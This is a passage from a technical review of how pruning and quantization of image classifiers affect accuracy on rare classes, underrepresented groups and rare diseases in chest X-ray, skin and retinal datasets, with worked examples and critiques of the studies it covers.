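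The 637 classes include some that did relatively better as well as some that did worse, and the count does not measure how much their relative accuracy changed. With 30 networks in each group, a shift of about 1 point is enough to be statistically significant if a class's accuracy typically varies by 2 points between training runs.

The result also provides little evidence about rare classes, because ImageNet has no long tail. Most of its classes have about 1,300 training images, and even the smallest have more than 700. Pruning redistributed accuracy among classes that are about equally common, so most of the differences must come from something other than class size, such as how varied a class is or how easily it is confused with others.

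Hooker and colleagues looked for rarity in single images instead. They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if the most common label from the pruned networks differed from the most common label from the unpruned ones. For example, a photograph is a PIE if 22 of 30 unpruned networks label it "ambulance" and 17 of 30 pruned networks label it "minibus". PIEs tended to be atypical or noisy, and people also found them harder to label. An unusual image can belong to a common class, so this result supports a claim about unusual images more than one about rare classes.

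A PIE is also not necessarily an error. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021), which proposes other measures of bias in compressed models, points out that some of these disagreements are harmless. The pruned networks might be right, or both the pruned and original networks might be wrong. For a clinic, the images that matter are those the original network got right and the compressed one gets wrong.

### Underrepresented groups in face photographs

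Hooker and colleagues studied underrepresentation more directly in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, some much rarer than others. Underrepresented attributes were more common among the images whose predictions changed after compression than in the training set.

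*Compress and Compare* (2024), which introduces a tool for inspecting compressed models, repeats the blond-hair task with an 18-layer ResNet at up to 99% compression. It treats men and older people as the underrepresented groups to check. The original and compressed models classify many images differently.

This is better evidence about rarity than the ImageNet result, but the rare group, blond men, is still only part of a class and has the same label as blond women. The network may have learned to use cues associated with women, and pruning could then harm blond men by making it rely more on those cues. Neither experiment varied the number of images in a class while holding everything else fixed.

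### A bound on what each group can lose

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a theory of why a small group might lose more. Write $\theta$ for the trained network's weights, and $\bar\theta$ for the same weights after pruning has set some of them to zero. The extra loss of a group $a$, written $R(a)$, is its average loss after pruning minus its average loss before. (Loss here is the training loss, not lost accuracy.) Tran and colleagues show that

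$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta - \theta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta - \theta\|^2 + O\!\left(\|\bar\theta - \theta\|^3\right)$$

The distance $\|\bar\theta - \theta\|$ measures how far pruning moved the weights. It equals the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights and is the same for every group. In the ten-weight example, it is 0.50 when pruning ranks weights within each layer and 0.19 when it ranks them globally.

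The vector $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, and its length $\|g_a\|$ measures how steeply that loss changes with the weights. The Hessian $H_a$ is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda(H_a)$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. If a group's gradient and curvature are both small, small changes to the weights barely affect its loss. The last term is the approximation's error, which is small only if the weights move a small distance.

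Common and rare groups differ in slope because training minimises the average loss over all the images. When training reaches a stationary point, where the average slope is zero, the slopes of the individual groups can still be far from zero as long as they cancel. With $n_a$ images in one group and $n_b$ in the other,

$$n_a\,g_a + n_b\,g_b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|g_b\| = \frac{n_a}{n_b}\,\|g_a\|$$

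If a common class has 10,000 images and a rare class has 100, the rare class's average gradient is 100 times as large as the common class's. The 100 rare images can therefore offset the effect of the 10,000 common ones on the weights.

The next table puts invented but plausible values into the bound, with a pruning distance of 2.

| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10,000 | 100 |
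| Gradient length | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Slope term (gradient × 2) | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Largest curvature | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Curvature term (½ × curvature × 2²) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Most the loss can rise, ignoring the last term | 0.102 | 0.6 |

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right class. If that probability starts at 80%, a loss increase of 0.6 on a rare-class image would cut it to 44%, and another class could then score higher. An increase of 0.102 on a common-class image would cut it only to 72%, so the right class would still rank first.

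The theory also predicts the higher curvature for the rare class in this example. For a classifier with two classes, Tran and colleagues show that curvature depends on how large the prediction errors are and how close the predictions are to the decision boundary. If $f$ is the predicted probability, the closeness term is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%. Other things equal, an image predicted at 50% contributes about 25 times as much curvature as one predicted at 99%. Small changes in the weights can easily push an image near 50% over the boundary.

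### How well the theory matches experiments

Tran and colleagues tested this on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, to classify ethnicity, so each ethnic group was its own class and the effect of class size could be tested directly. White faces made up 42% of the data and the group called "Others" 7%. Before pruning, the network had a small gradient and high accuracy on white faces, and a large gradient and much lower accuracy on "Others". As they pruned more weights, accuracy on white faces held steady and then rose slightly, while accuracy on "Others" fell sharply.

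This fits the theory, but the imbalance is only six to one, compared with 507 to 1 in the chest X-ray data. "Others" also combines people who fit none of the four named groups, so it is probably hard to recognise as well as rare. The experiment cannot separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

The same paper also contains a contrary result, from a small network with two convolutional layers and three ordinary ones. With standard pruning, the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity, 18.6 at 50%, 15.2 at 70% and 13.4 at 90%. The gap narrowed above 50% sparsity, while overall accuracy stayed between 53% and 56% throughout. Unequal effects are therefore common, but they do not always appear.

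Such cases are consistent with the theory because the bound is an upper limit on the damage and its slope term ignores direction. In the example, the gradients of the two classes point in opposite directions, so any change to the weights that raises the rare class's loss by 0.2 per image lowers the common class's by 0.002. Pruning could equally move the weights the other way and lower the rare class's loss by 0.2. To a first approximation, the theory predicts that the rare class's loss will change more, for better or worse. The reasons to expect harm are the curvature term and the experimental evidence.

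The rule that smaller groups have larger gradients is also exact only for two groups. With three or more, the gradients of two common classes can cancel each other, leaving a rare class with no gradient. Weight decay also disturbs the balance, because the image gradients must then cancel the weight-decay term as well as one another.

A more serious limit is that the bound gives little information about pruning when a network fits every training image. If the network gives each rare image its correct label with near certainty, the errors are close to zero, and so are the gradient and the curvature. The bound's two main terms then vanish for common and rare classes alike. Large networks trained for a long time on small medical datasets are usually in this state. They may still do badly on new images of the rare disease, and pruning may make that worse.

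### Weak classes lose more, but only after heavy pruning

Good and colleagues tested whether pruning makes classes that already did worse than average fall further behind when all classes have the same number of images. They used four balanced datasets, including the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. They pruned each network to five sparsities between 50% and 98%.

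They measured each class's relative distance from the average as its recall minus overall accuracy, divided by overall accuracy. In their example, two classes have recalls of 90% and 70%, and overall accuracy is 80%. Pruning lowers the recalls to 70% and 50% and the accuracy to 60%. Each class is still 10 points from the average, but its relative distance has grown from 10/80 to 10/60, a factor of 1.33. To summarise a whole network, they fitted a straight line relating every class's relative distance after pruning to its relative distance before. A slope above 1 means pruning widened the relative differences, and a slope below 1 means it narrowed them.

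| Weights removed | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| 75% | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.06 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 1.24 |
| 98% | 78.7% | 1.79 |

These are averages for a 56-layer ResNet and magnitude pruning. If the unpruned model has an accuracy of 89%, a weak class with recall 10% below that starts at 80.1%. At 98% sparsity, a slope of 1.79 would put its recall 17.9% below the new average, at 64.6%. The weak class would lose 15.5 points, compared with 10.3 for the average and about 5 for a class that started 10% above average, at 97.9%. At 50% sparsity, the weak class would gain slightly.

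The damage was worse for smaller networks. At high sparsities, a 20-layer ResNet showed a steeper slope than a 110-layer one that had lost the same share of its weights. Harder datasets also made the slope steeper, so an engineer who heavily prunes a compact architecture for a difficult task faces both problems.

Lower accuracy alone does not explain the widening. When Good and colleagues removed weights at random, accuracy fell to 64.5% at just 50% sparsity, but the classes that had been weak before were not the ones that became weaker. The pattern depends on which weights go. (Good and colleagues also designed a pruning rule that lessens the effect.)

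The narrowing at moderate sparsities is harder to explain. Some of the apparent benefit of light pruning may come from the extra training that pruned networks get, which can improve a network even when no weights are removed. This study is about hard classes. Its classes are all the same size, so rarity cannot have caused the differences between them, and the results don't show how much rarity would add.

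### Memorised examples

Feldman offers a different explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), arguing that learning from long-tailed data requires memorising some labels. A class usually contains many kinds of image, and some kinds appear in the training set only once. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish an image of a rare but real kind from a mistake. If there are many rare kinds, fitting all such images improves accuracy on new ones.

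Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of image each occur at a rate of one in 10,000, making up 10% of the data in total. In a training set of 10,000 images, about 37% of these kinds will appear exactly once. If fitting that one example lets the network recognise later images of the same kind, memorising these single examples can raise accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points. A network that ignores them as probable noise loses this gain, nearly all of it on the rare kinds.

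Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang gave the idea a measurable form in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ is

$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ in training}\,] - \Pr[\,j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ left out}\,]$$

where the probabilities are over many training runs with different random starts. Memorisation is an image's influence on itself. If 90 of 100 networks trained with a particular X-ray label it correctly, and only 20 of 100 trained without it do, its memorisation score is 0.7. The other 0.2 is what networks can work out from the rest of the data.

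Feldman and Zhang conclude that any technique that limits memorisation will disproportionately harm underrepresented groups, and they name model compression as a probable example. Researchers had already seen this effect with differential privacy, a method that prevents a model from depending much on any one person's data. Compression doesn't guarantee such a limit, so researchers need to measure its effect on memorisation.

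Dam, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) tested the link on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression*. Retraining without each of the 50,000 images in turn would take millions of runs, so they used Feldman and Zhang's shortcut. For each architecture, they trained 100 networks, each without a random 30% of the images, and compared the networks that had seen an image with those that had not. They then compressed a 56-layer ResNet with several loss functions and found the test images whose predictions changed. If the theory is right, these should be the images whose correct classification depended most on particular training examples.

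The results pointed that way for every loss function, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Dam and colleagues averaged the influence on each test image over the entire training set, which may partly explain the weak results. If a test image depends heavily on one training image, with an influence of 0.5, that adds only 0.00001 to its average, because the other 49,999 images have almost no influence. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images per class, so the "long tail" in the title refers to unusual images rather than rare classes.

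The benefit of memorising rare examples depends on their labels being right. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained linear models with 10,000 input features on 1,000 examples, in which even the most common rare features appeared only about 10 times. The models fitted the training data almost perfectly, and for most settings their error on rare features was roughly proportional to the noise in the labels. This is a reason to be cautious about the chest X-ray labels that Holste and colleagues extracted from written reports. If a wrongly labelled scan is one of the few examples of a disease, memorising it does harm, and a pruned network would lose nothing useful by forgetting it.

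Larger networks often memorise an ordinary image less than small ones do, because they can predict its label from the other training images. Only some images need more capacity to memorise. The memorisation account is therefore plausible for a narrow set of examples, but a poor guide to how a whole class will perform after compression.

### Networks that kept under 10% of their weights

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) provide the strongest counter-evidence in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. Using the CelebA photographs again, they pruned ResNet-18 networks to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity and repeated every experiment five times. Networks with 5 to 10% of their weights left were as accurate as the originals and showed no substantial increase in bias. Average accuracy across the 40 attributes was 90.4% for the unpruned networks, 91.0% at 90% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%.

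Their main measure was bias amplification. If men make up 80% of the people with a double chin in the test photographs, but 85% of the people the network labels as having one, the amplification is 0.05. The network is exaggerating a real correlation, presumably because it uses signs that a person is a man as a shortcut. The unpruned networks already had an amplification of 0.053 for this attribute. Across all attributes, amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more steeply after that.

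Iofinova and colleagues avoided the loss of accuracy that Hooker and colleagues had seen at 90% sparsity, and they credit this to global ranking of the weights and a longer training schedule. They ranked weights across the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues had pruned each layer by the same proportion. Global ranking moves the weights a shorter distance for the same sparsity, so the bound of Tran and colleagues also predicts that it does less harm. The networks trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with gradual pruning that began after the tenth.

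The other condition was that each network learned all 40 attributes at once, which seems to have forced it to build general-purpose features. When Iofinova and colleagues trained networks on one attribute at a time, the bias hardly changed with sparsity, but it was high from the start. For "oval face", the unpruned single-attribute network had a bias amplification of 0.15 with respect to men, compared with 0.04 for the network trained on all 40 attributes. The single-attribute network was about as biased before pruning as the 40-attribute network became at 99.5% sparsity, so a finding that pruning added no bias does not mean that a network has little bias. A medical model that learns a single disease is more like the single-attribute network.

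Bias amplification is also a poor measure of rare-class performance because it is not directly affected by a tendency to underpredict rare attributes. Iofinova and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a clinic would fear underprediction. The researchers measured underprediction separately, by dividing the number of times the network predicted the less common value of an attribute by the number of times that value actually occurred. The average was 0.90 for the unpruned networks and 0.81 for the sparsest. At those averages, if 1,000 people had a trait, the network would find at most about 900 of them before pruning and 810 at the highest sparsity.

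Much of this is a problem with the classification threshold. At 99% sparsity the networks still ranked images as well as the originals did, with an average AUROC of 81.0 against 80.5 (out of 100), though it fell to 79.7 at 99.5%. The pruned networks' scores for rarer attributes had drifted below the default threshold. When Iofinova and colleagues reset the threshold for each attribute using held-out images, bias amplification fell at every sparsity and nearly vanished at sparsities up to 90%. The images that change class after pruning are mostly those the original network was already unsure about. Having people label the most uncertain 5% of images reduced the average bias amplification of the sparsest networks by 23%, and labelling 10% reduced it by 35%.

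Average accuracy can also improve while pruning makes a network more biased. In the CelebA networks, it peaked at 91.5%, at sparsities of 98% and 99%, where bias amplification had already risen. Good and colleagues, however, saw the gaps between classes widen at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

The favourable result is limited by the data and models tested. CelebA's attributes split about 80 to 20 on average, and none is as rare as a disease that appears in one X-ray in a thousand. A ResNet-18 with 90% of its weights removed still has about a million left. MobileNetV1, a smaller network built for phones, followed the same pattern, but problems appeared at slightly lower sparsities.

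### How INT8 rounds a calculation

A typical calculation inside a network multiplies a few inputs by their weights and adds up the results. In INT8, each number becomes a whole-number code that counts steps. With a step of 0.01 for both inputs and weights, the calculation looks like this:

| | Original | INT8 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.834, −0.291, 0.004 | 83, −29, 0 |
| Inputs | 1.234, 0.567, 2.500 | 123, 57, 250 |
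| Sum | 0.874 | 8,556 |

Each product is in steps of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the integer 8,556 represents about 0.856, and the error is about 0.019. These errors accumulate through the layers and partly cancel. They change the predicted class only when two classes have nearly equal scores, so images close to the decision boundary are at risk from rounding, as they are from pruning. If a small network is less certain about a rare disease than about a common one, rounding will change its prediction for a larger share of the rare cases.

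The weights are fixed after training, so the step can be set directly from their range. The inputs to each layer vary from image to image, so software chooses their step in advance by running perhaps a few hundred calibration images through the network and recording how large the values get. In this example, the calibration images produced inputs between 0 and 2.55, and the 256 codes cover that range in steps of 0.01.

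An image unlike the calibration images can produce values outside the range. If its first input is 3.4 instead of 1.234, the exact sum is 2.681. INT8 has no code above 255, so it cuts the input off at 2.55, and the sum comes out as 1.951. The error is 0.73, about 40 times as large as before. Widening the range to 5.10 would avoid this, but it would double the rounding step to 0.02 for every image.

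The choice of calibration images is important for rare classes. If an engineer picks 500 images at random and a disease appears in one image in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 shows it. This does harm only if the disease produces unusually large values inside the network, which it may not. The engineer can deliberately include some images of each rare class with almost no extra work. Alternatively, the engineer can recompute the range of values for each image while the model is running, which takes more computation, or quantize only the weights.

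### Quantization compared with pruning

Hooker and colleagues also quantized their ImageNet networks and judged quantization less harmful than pruning. That is fair if the comparison is with 90% sparsity, which shifted accuracy on 637 classes and lowered overall accuracy by 4 points. But the harm rises with the overall loss of accuracy, so it is better to compare pruned and quantized networks that have the same average accuracy.

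In their results, networks quantized to fixed-point INT8 using calibration images and networks with 30% of their weights removed both had a top-1 accuracy of 76.46%, 0.22 points below the original. INT8 caused statistically significant shifts in 119 classes and pruning in 68, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Light pruning therefore had barely any detectable effect on individual classes, while INT8 clearly had some.

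At the same file size, INT8 still probably does less harm than pruning. INT8 cuts the memory for the weights by three-quarters. Pruning 30% of the weights saves at most 30%, and less in practice because the device must also store the positions of the remaining weights. To match INT8's saving, pruning would need a sparsity of at least 75%, well into the range where Hooker and colleagues found larger shifts. As with the pruning results, the classes are nearly balanced, so the 119 need not be rare ones.

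Quantization to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values per weight, and its effects appear in unusual conditions before they appear on ordinary test images. *Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) quantized the weights of several pretrained networks without calibration images, then tested the networks on ImageNet and on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur or low contrast. The network in the table is DeiT-S, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

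| Test images | Original | 4-bit weights | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% | 78.94% | 0.91 |
| Low contrast, most severe | 39.46% | 33.84% | 5.62 |
| Gaussian noise, most severe | 33.18% | 28.88% | 4.30 |

The loss on low-contrast images is six times the loss on clean ones. Fog similarly reduces contrast in images from a car's camera, and a test on clear daytime images would miss most of the loss.

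The ResNet-50 in the same experiments lost only 0.15 points, on one type of noise, but it was hardly quantized. Its size fell from 97.79 to 91.02 megabytes, about what quantizing only its last layer would save, so its convolutions evidently stayed at full precision. The result therefore doesn't show how well a convolutional network, the usual kind in small devices, performs with 4-bit weights.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by training a small add-on for the last layer. It regained 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost on low-contrast images and 0.42 of the 4.30 lost on Gaussian noise. On the ResNet-50, the add-on raised accuracy under impulse noise, which scatters black and white pixels over the image, from 19.68% to 27.04%. The original network scored only 19.83%, so most of that gain must come from the extra training rather than from undoing the rounding. All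 these figures are averages over every class in datasets without a long tail, so they don't show whether 4-bit weights reduce accuracy more on rare classes than on common ones.

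## Rare diseases in compressed medical image classifiers

Most of the pruning experiments used datasets without a long tail of rare classes, but chest X-ray collections have one. In networks trained on these collections, pruning generally reduces AP by a larger fraction for rare diseases than for common ones, and AP for rare diseases starts to fall at lower sparsity. Part of that difference comes from the way AP behaves when a disease is rare. Whether a patient goes undiagnosed also depends on the threshold that turns a score into a decision.

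### Pruning chest X-ray classifiers

Holste and colleagues studied pruning on NIH-CXR-LT and on MIMIC-CXR-LT, a collection of 257,018 X-rays with 19 labels. In MIMIC-CXR-LT, 73,641 training images show support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, while 373 have the rarest label, a catch-all for unusual findings in the lining of the lung. They trained a ResNet-50 on each collection 30 times, then applied global magnitude pruning up to 95% sparsity in steps of 5 percentage points, with no further training.

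Mean AP first fell significantly at 65% sparsity on NIH-CXR-LT and at 60% on MIMIC-CXR-LT, and dropped steeply at higher sparsity. Holste and colleagues suggest that a ResNet-50 is much larger than the task requires, since more than half of its trained weights had a magnitude below 0.01. The networks would probably have tolerated more pruning with further training. Iofinova and colleagues pruned CelebA networks gradually while training them, and those networks kept their accuracy beyond 90% sparsity.

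To compare diseases, Holste and colleagues drew a "forgettability curve" for each one. For disease $c$ at sparsity $k$, the curve's height is

$$F_c(k) = \operatorname{median}_i \left( \frac{AP_{i,k,c} - AP_{i,0,c}}{AP_{i,0,c}} \right)$$

where $i$ runs over the 30 networks and $AP_{i,0,c}$ is the network's score before pruning. If a typical network's AP for hernia falls from 0.20 to 0.15 at 70% sparsity, the curve is at −25% there.

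They then compared these curves with each disease's frequency (its number of training images), using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Frequency had a correlation of 0.61 on NIH-CXR-LT and 0.93 on MIMIC-CXR-LT with the sparsity at which a disease first lost 20% of its AP, and 0.75 on both datasets with the change in AP at 95% sparsity. Rare diseases thus tended to lose AP at lower sparsity and to lose a larger share of it.

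### A floor under the common diseases

A network that ranks X-rays at random has an AP roughly equal to the disease's share of the images. This limits how far the AP of a common label can fall. In the NIH-CXR-LT test set, 38% of the X-rays have the label "No Finding" and 0.3% show a hernia. The next table assumes that AP starts at 0.70 for "No Finding" and 0.10 for hernia, and that pruning removes half of the network's advantage over chance on each label.

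| | No Finding | Hernia |
|---|---|---|
| AP before pruning | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| AP of a random ranking | 0.38 | 0.003 |
| AP with half the advantage gone | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Loss in AP | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Loss as a share of the original AP | 23% | 49% |

The network has lost the same proportion of its advantage over chance on both labels, but the relative loss is twice as large for hernia. The relative loss for hernia would pass the 20% mark once the network had lost about a fifth of that advantage, while for "No Finding" the network would have to lose more than two-fifths. If pruning removed the advantage entirely, the relative losses would be 97% for hernia and 46% for "No Finding". In points, the loss is always larger for "No Finding".

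Some of the correlation with frequency is therefore built into the measure, especially at 95% sparsity, where the networks have nearly collapsed. The effect should be larger on MIMIC-CXR-LT, where eight of the 19 labels appear in more than 17% of test images, compared with three of 20 on NIH-CXR-LT. That may be one reason the correlation with early loss was so much higher on MIMIC-CXR-LT. Subtracting the chance level from every AP before computing the relative change would remove the problem, but Holste and colleagues did not do this.

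Another of their results does not depend on AP. For each image, they compared how the unpruned networks and those at 90% sparsity ranked the 20 labels, and they called the 5% of images with the least agreement pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs). The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among PIEs as among the other images, and images with four or more diseases were 3.2 times as common. Since a rare finding often comes with several others, the two results may partly reflect the same images.

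### Diseases that occur together

Two diseases with similar frequencies tended to have similar forgettability curves, and so did two diseases that often appear in the same patient. Holste and colleagues measured the distance $D$ between two curves as their mean squared difference. They fitted it to the gap in frequency, $d$ (the difference between the natural logarithms of the two counts), and a measure of overlap, $c$:

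$$D = 0.27 + 0.21\,d - 0.05\,c - 0.31\,d\,c$$

The overlap $c$ is the number of X-rays showing both diseases divided by the number showing at least one, with the result raised to the power of 1/4. For infiltration and hernia, which rarely occur together, $c$ is 0.15, and each unit of $d$ adds about 0.16 to the distance. For emphysema and pneumomediastinum, $c$ is 0.37, and each unit adds about 0.10. Based on frequency alone, the expected distance between the second pair's curves was 0.58, but the measured distance was 0.18.

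A likely explanation is that the rare disease benefits from features the network learned for the common one. This helps most patients with the rare disease, but it may not help those who have the rare disease alone. If a network recognises pneumomediastinum partly by the emphysema that accompanies it, the AP for pneumomediastinum could change little after pruning even if the network misses the cases without emphysema. Checking this would require scoring those cases separately.

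### What six radiologists saw

Holste and colleagues also tested whether people find the images on which the networks disagree difficult. Six radiologists each examined 40 X-rays, half of them PIEs, with their dataset labels. They rated image quality and difficulty from 1 to 5 and said whether they fully agreed with the labels.

| | PIEs | Other X-rays | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement with the labels | 55% | 57.5% | 0.35 |
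| Image quality | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of diagnosis | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

All three differences suggest that PIEs are harder, but none is statistically significant, and the difference in agreement is three X-rays out of 120. Each radiologist had a different set of images, so the study can't distinguish the difficulty of the X-rays from the strictness of the readers.

The low agreement on ordinary X-rays matters more. Radiologists rejected some part of the labelling on more than two in five of them. An X-ray can have several labels, and one wrong or missing label is enough for a rejection, but the study calculates every AP against these same labels. With only 62 hernias in the test set, a few labelling errors could noticeably change the hernia AP.

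### Four pruning methods

Khalid and colleagues tested whether rare diseases lose more performance under other pruning methods, on both chest X-rays and skin lesions. They used a ResNet-50 and the smaller DenseNet-121, which has 8 million parameters, at 20 levels of sparsity. The skin images come from ISIC-2019, which contains close-up photographs in eight categories. The most common category, the ordinary mole, has 10,944 training images, and the rarest, dermatofibroma, has 203. Dermatofibroma is a harmless growth, so the rarest class in this dataset is not the most dangerous one.

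SNIP scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.02. SNIP would remove the first weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the second because it is smaller. GraSP also uses the Hessian and keeps the weights whose removal would most weaken the gradients that drive training.

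| Method | Training after pruning | Mean AP as sparsity rises |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Yes | Falls most gradually |
| GraSP | Yes | Drops at once, then falls slowly |
| Magnitude | No | Holds up well, then collapses at high sparsity |
| Random | No | Collapses at low sparsity |

Rarer classes generally lost 20% of their AP at lower sparsity than more common classes did, and had lost more AP by 95% sparsity. This held for all four pruning methods, both datasets and both networks, with exceptions among individual classes. SNIP preserved the rare classes best, and some classes improved at low to moderate sparsity.

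The second column of the table shows why the comparison between methods is unfair. Khalid and colleagues used SNIP and GraSP to choose which weights to keep before training the networks on medical images, so those networks could adjust their remaining weights to the task. They pruned the other networks after training and tested them without further training. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge this difference but still attribute SNIP's advantage to how it chooses weights. Training after pruning is at least as plausible a cause, because SNIP's score comes from a loss averaged over all the images, and a disease found in 0.2% of them hardly affects that average. Even without training after pruning, magnitude pruning slightly outperformed SNIP on chest X-rays with the ResNet-50 until its performance collapsed.

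The fair comparisons are between SNIP and GraSP, and between magnitude and random pruning. GraSP's immediate drop shows that training after pruning doesn't guarantee a good result. An experiment that pruned by magnitude and then trained for as long as the SNIP networks were trained would settle how much SNIP's rule contributes.

### Why rare diseases might lose more

Khalid and colleagues propose that networks learn redundant features for common diseases. A network sees thousands of X-rays with fluid around the lungs, so it may learn several ways to recognise the condition, but it may learn only one for hernia. If each way depends on a single feature and pruning removes half of all features at random, a disease with five features would lose all of them about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a disease with one.

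This would explain why the pattern appears even under random pruning, which removes weights regardless of their function. But Khalid and colleagues did not count features or test whether rare diseases rely on fewer of them. They also measured relative change in AP, so the floor on AP for common diseases could also explain the pattern. Random pruning brought the networks close to collapse at low sparsity, and in a collapsed network rare classes show the largest relative losses whatever features they had. The result is also hard to compare with that of Good and colleagues, who measured recall on balanced photographs and found that random pruning did not disproportionately affect the weak classes.

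One test would be to remove features one at a time and record how many can be removed before each disease's AP, adjusted for chance, begins to fall. The hypothesis holds if AP falls after one or two removals for hernia but only after many for fluid around the lungs.

### Heat maps after pruning

Doctors sometimes check a classifier with a heat map that marks the parts of the image that contributed to its score. Khalid and colleagues made these heat maps with a common technique called Grad-CAM, which weights each of the network's feature maps by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. They then measured two properties of the heat maps.

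The first measure, stability, compares the most highlighted fifth of the image before and after pruning. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical maps and about 0.11 for two random ones. The second measure, faithfulness, is the average fall in the network's score as a program masks the highlighted regions in 20 steps. If masking them barely changes the score, the heat map did not show what the network was using.

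Both properties depended mainly on the pruning method. Under magnitude pruning, the maps barely changed at low sparsity and collapsed along with AP at high sparsity. Under SNIP, they drifted gradually and remained faithful even at 95% sparsity. At that sparsity, all the class-score gradients in the magnitude-pruned ResNet-50 for chest X-rays were close to zero, compared with 30% in the SNIP network and 29% in the unpruned one. Only 3% of the magnitude-pruned network's feature values were close to zero, so its features were still active, but the class score no longer responded to them. Grad-CAM weights feature maps by these gradients, so its weights were also close to zero.

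Khalid and colleagues found no consistent difference between rare and common diseases in either property, but their test was very unlikely to detect one. They computed the scores on 500 test images per dataset, chosen to keep the original class frequencies, so the chest X-ray sample would contain only one or two hernias. The faithfulness measure also excluded any case where the network gave the disease a score below 0.01, which probably removed many of the rare cases that the network missed.

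### Skin, breast, retina and tissue slides

Studies in other specialties cover quantization and small architectures, but few score rare diseases separately. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) tested quantized networks on ISIC-2019 and on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 skin photographs with 114 diagnoses. It compared patient groups, defined by skin type in Fitzpatrick17k and by recorded sex in ISIC-2019. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy in the worst-off group.

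| Network and images | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyViT, Fitzpatrick17k | 56.3%, 50.0% | 55.5%, 49.5% | 3.0%, 2.0% |
| ResNet-18, Fitzpatrick17k | 50.6%, 44.1% | 50.5%, 44.0% | 23.4%, 19.0% |
| TinyViT, ISIC-2019 | 84.8%, 82.9% | 84.6%, 82.5% | 53.3%, 47.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny, ISIC-2019 | 81.3%, 81.0% | 81.3%, 81.0% | 81.4%, 79.1% |

Almost nothing changed at 8 bits, but three of these networks failed outright at 4 bits. The last row is more worrying because 4-bit weights left average accuracy intact while the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. That network would have passed a check of average accuracy. Accuracy on a rare diagnosis could drop unnoticed in the same way, but Woergaard and Selvan did not report accuracy by disease.

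They quantized only the weights. Also quantizing the values that pass between layers can reduce accuracy more. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), full INT8 conversion lowered a ResNet-50 mammography classifier's accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5%, while a VGG-16 lost only 1 to 2%, so the loss on one network doesn't reliably predict the loss on another. Storing weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers is much safer but saves only half the memory. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (Kanneti and Shah, 2026) did this to a small brain-tumour classifier and found no loss in any class, though none of the classes was rare.

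In retinal imaging, the results for small architectures depend on the disease. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound, a 303-million-parameter model pretrained on eye images, with general-purpose networks such as the 27.6-million-parameter SwinV2-tiny. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

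| Task | Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | RETFound | 71.15% | 0.700 |
| | SwinV2-tiny | 69.61% | 0.702 |
| Detecting glaucoma | RETFound | 92.57% | 0.867 |
| | SwinV2-tiny | 93.19% | 0.848 |

The diabetic retinopathy images are spread unevenly over five grades of severity. The larger model is more accurate overall, but its advantage disappears when the grades are weighted equally, so it probably came from the common grades. For glaucoma, the small model is more accurate overall but does worse when the classes are weighted equally, which suggests that it is less accurate on the rarer ones. Each result comes from a single training run, and the differences are small enough that another run might reverse them. SwinV2-tiny is also bigger than most networks that run on a portable device.

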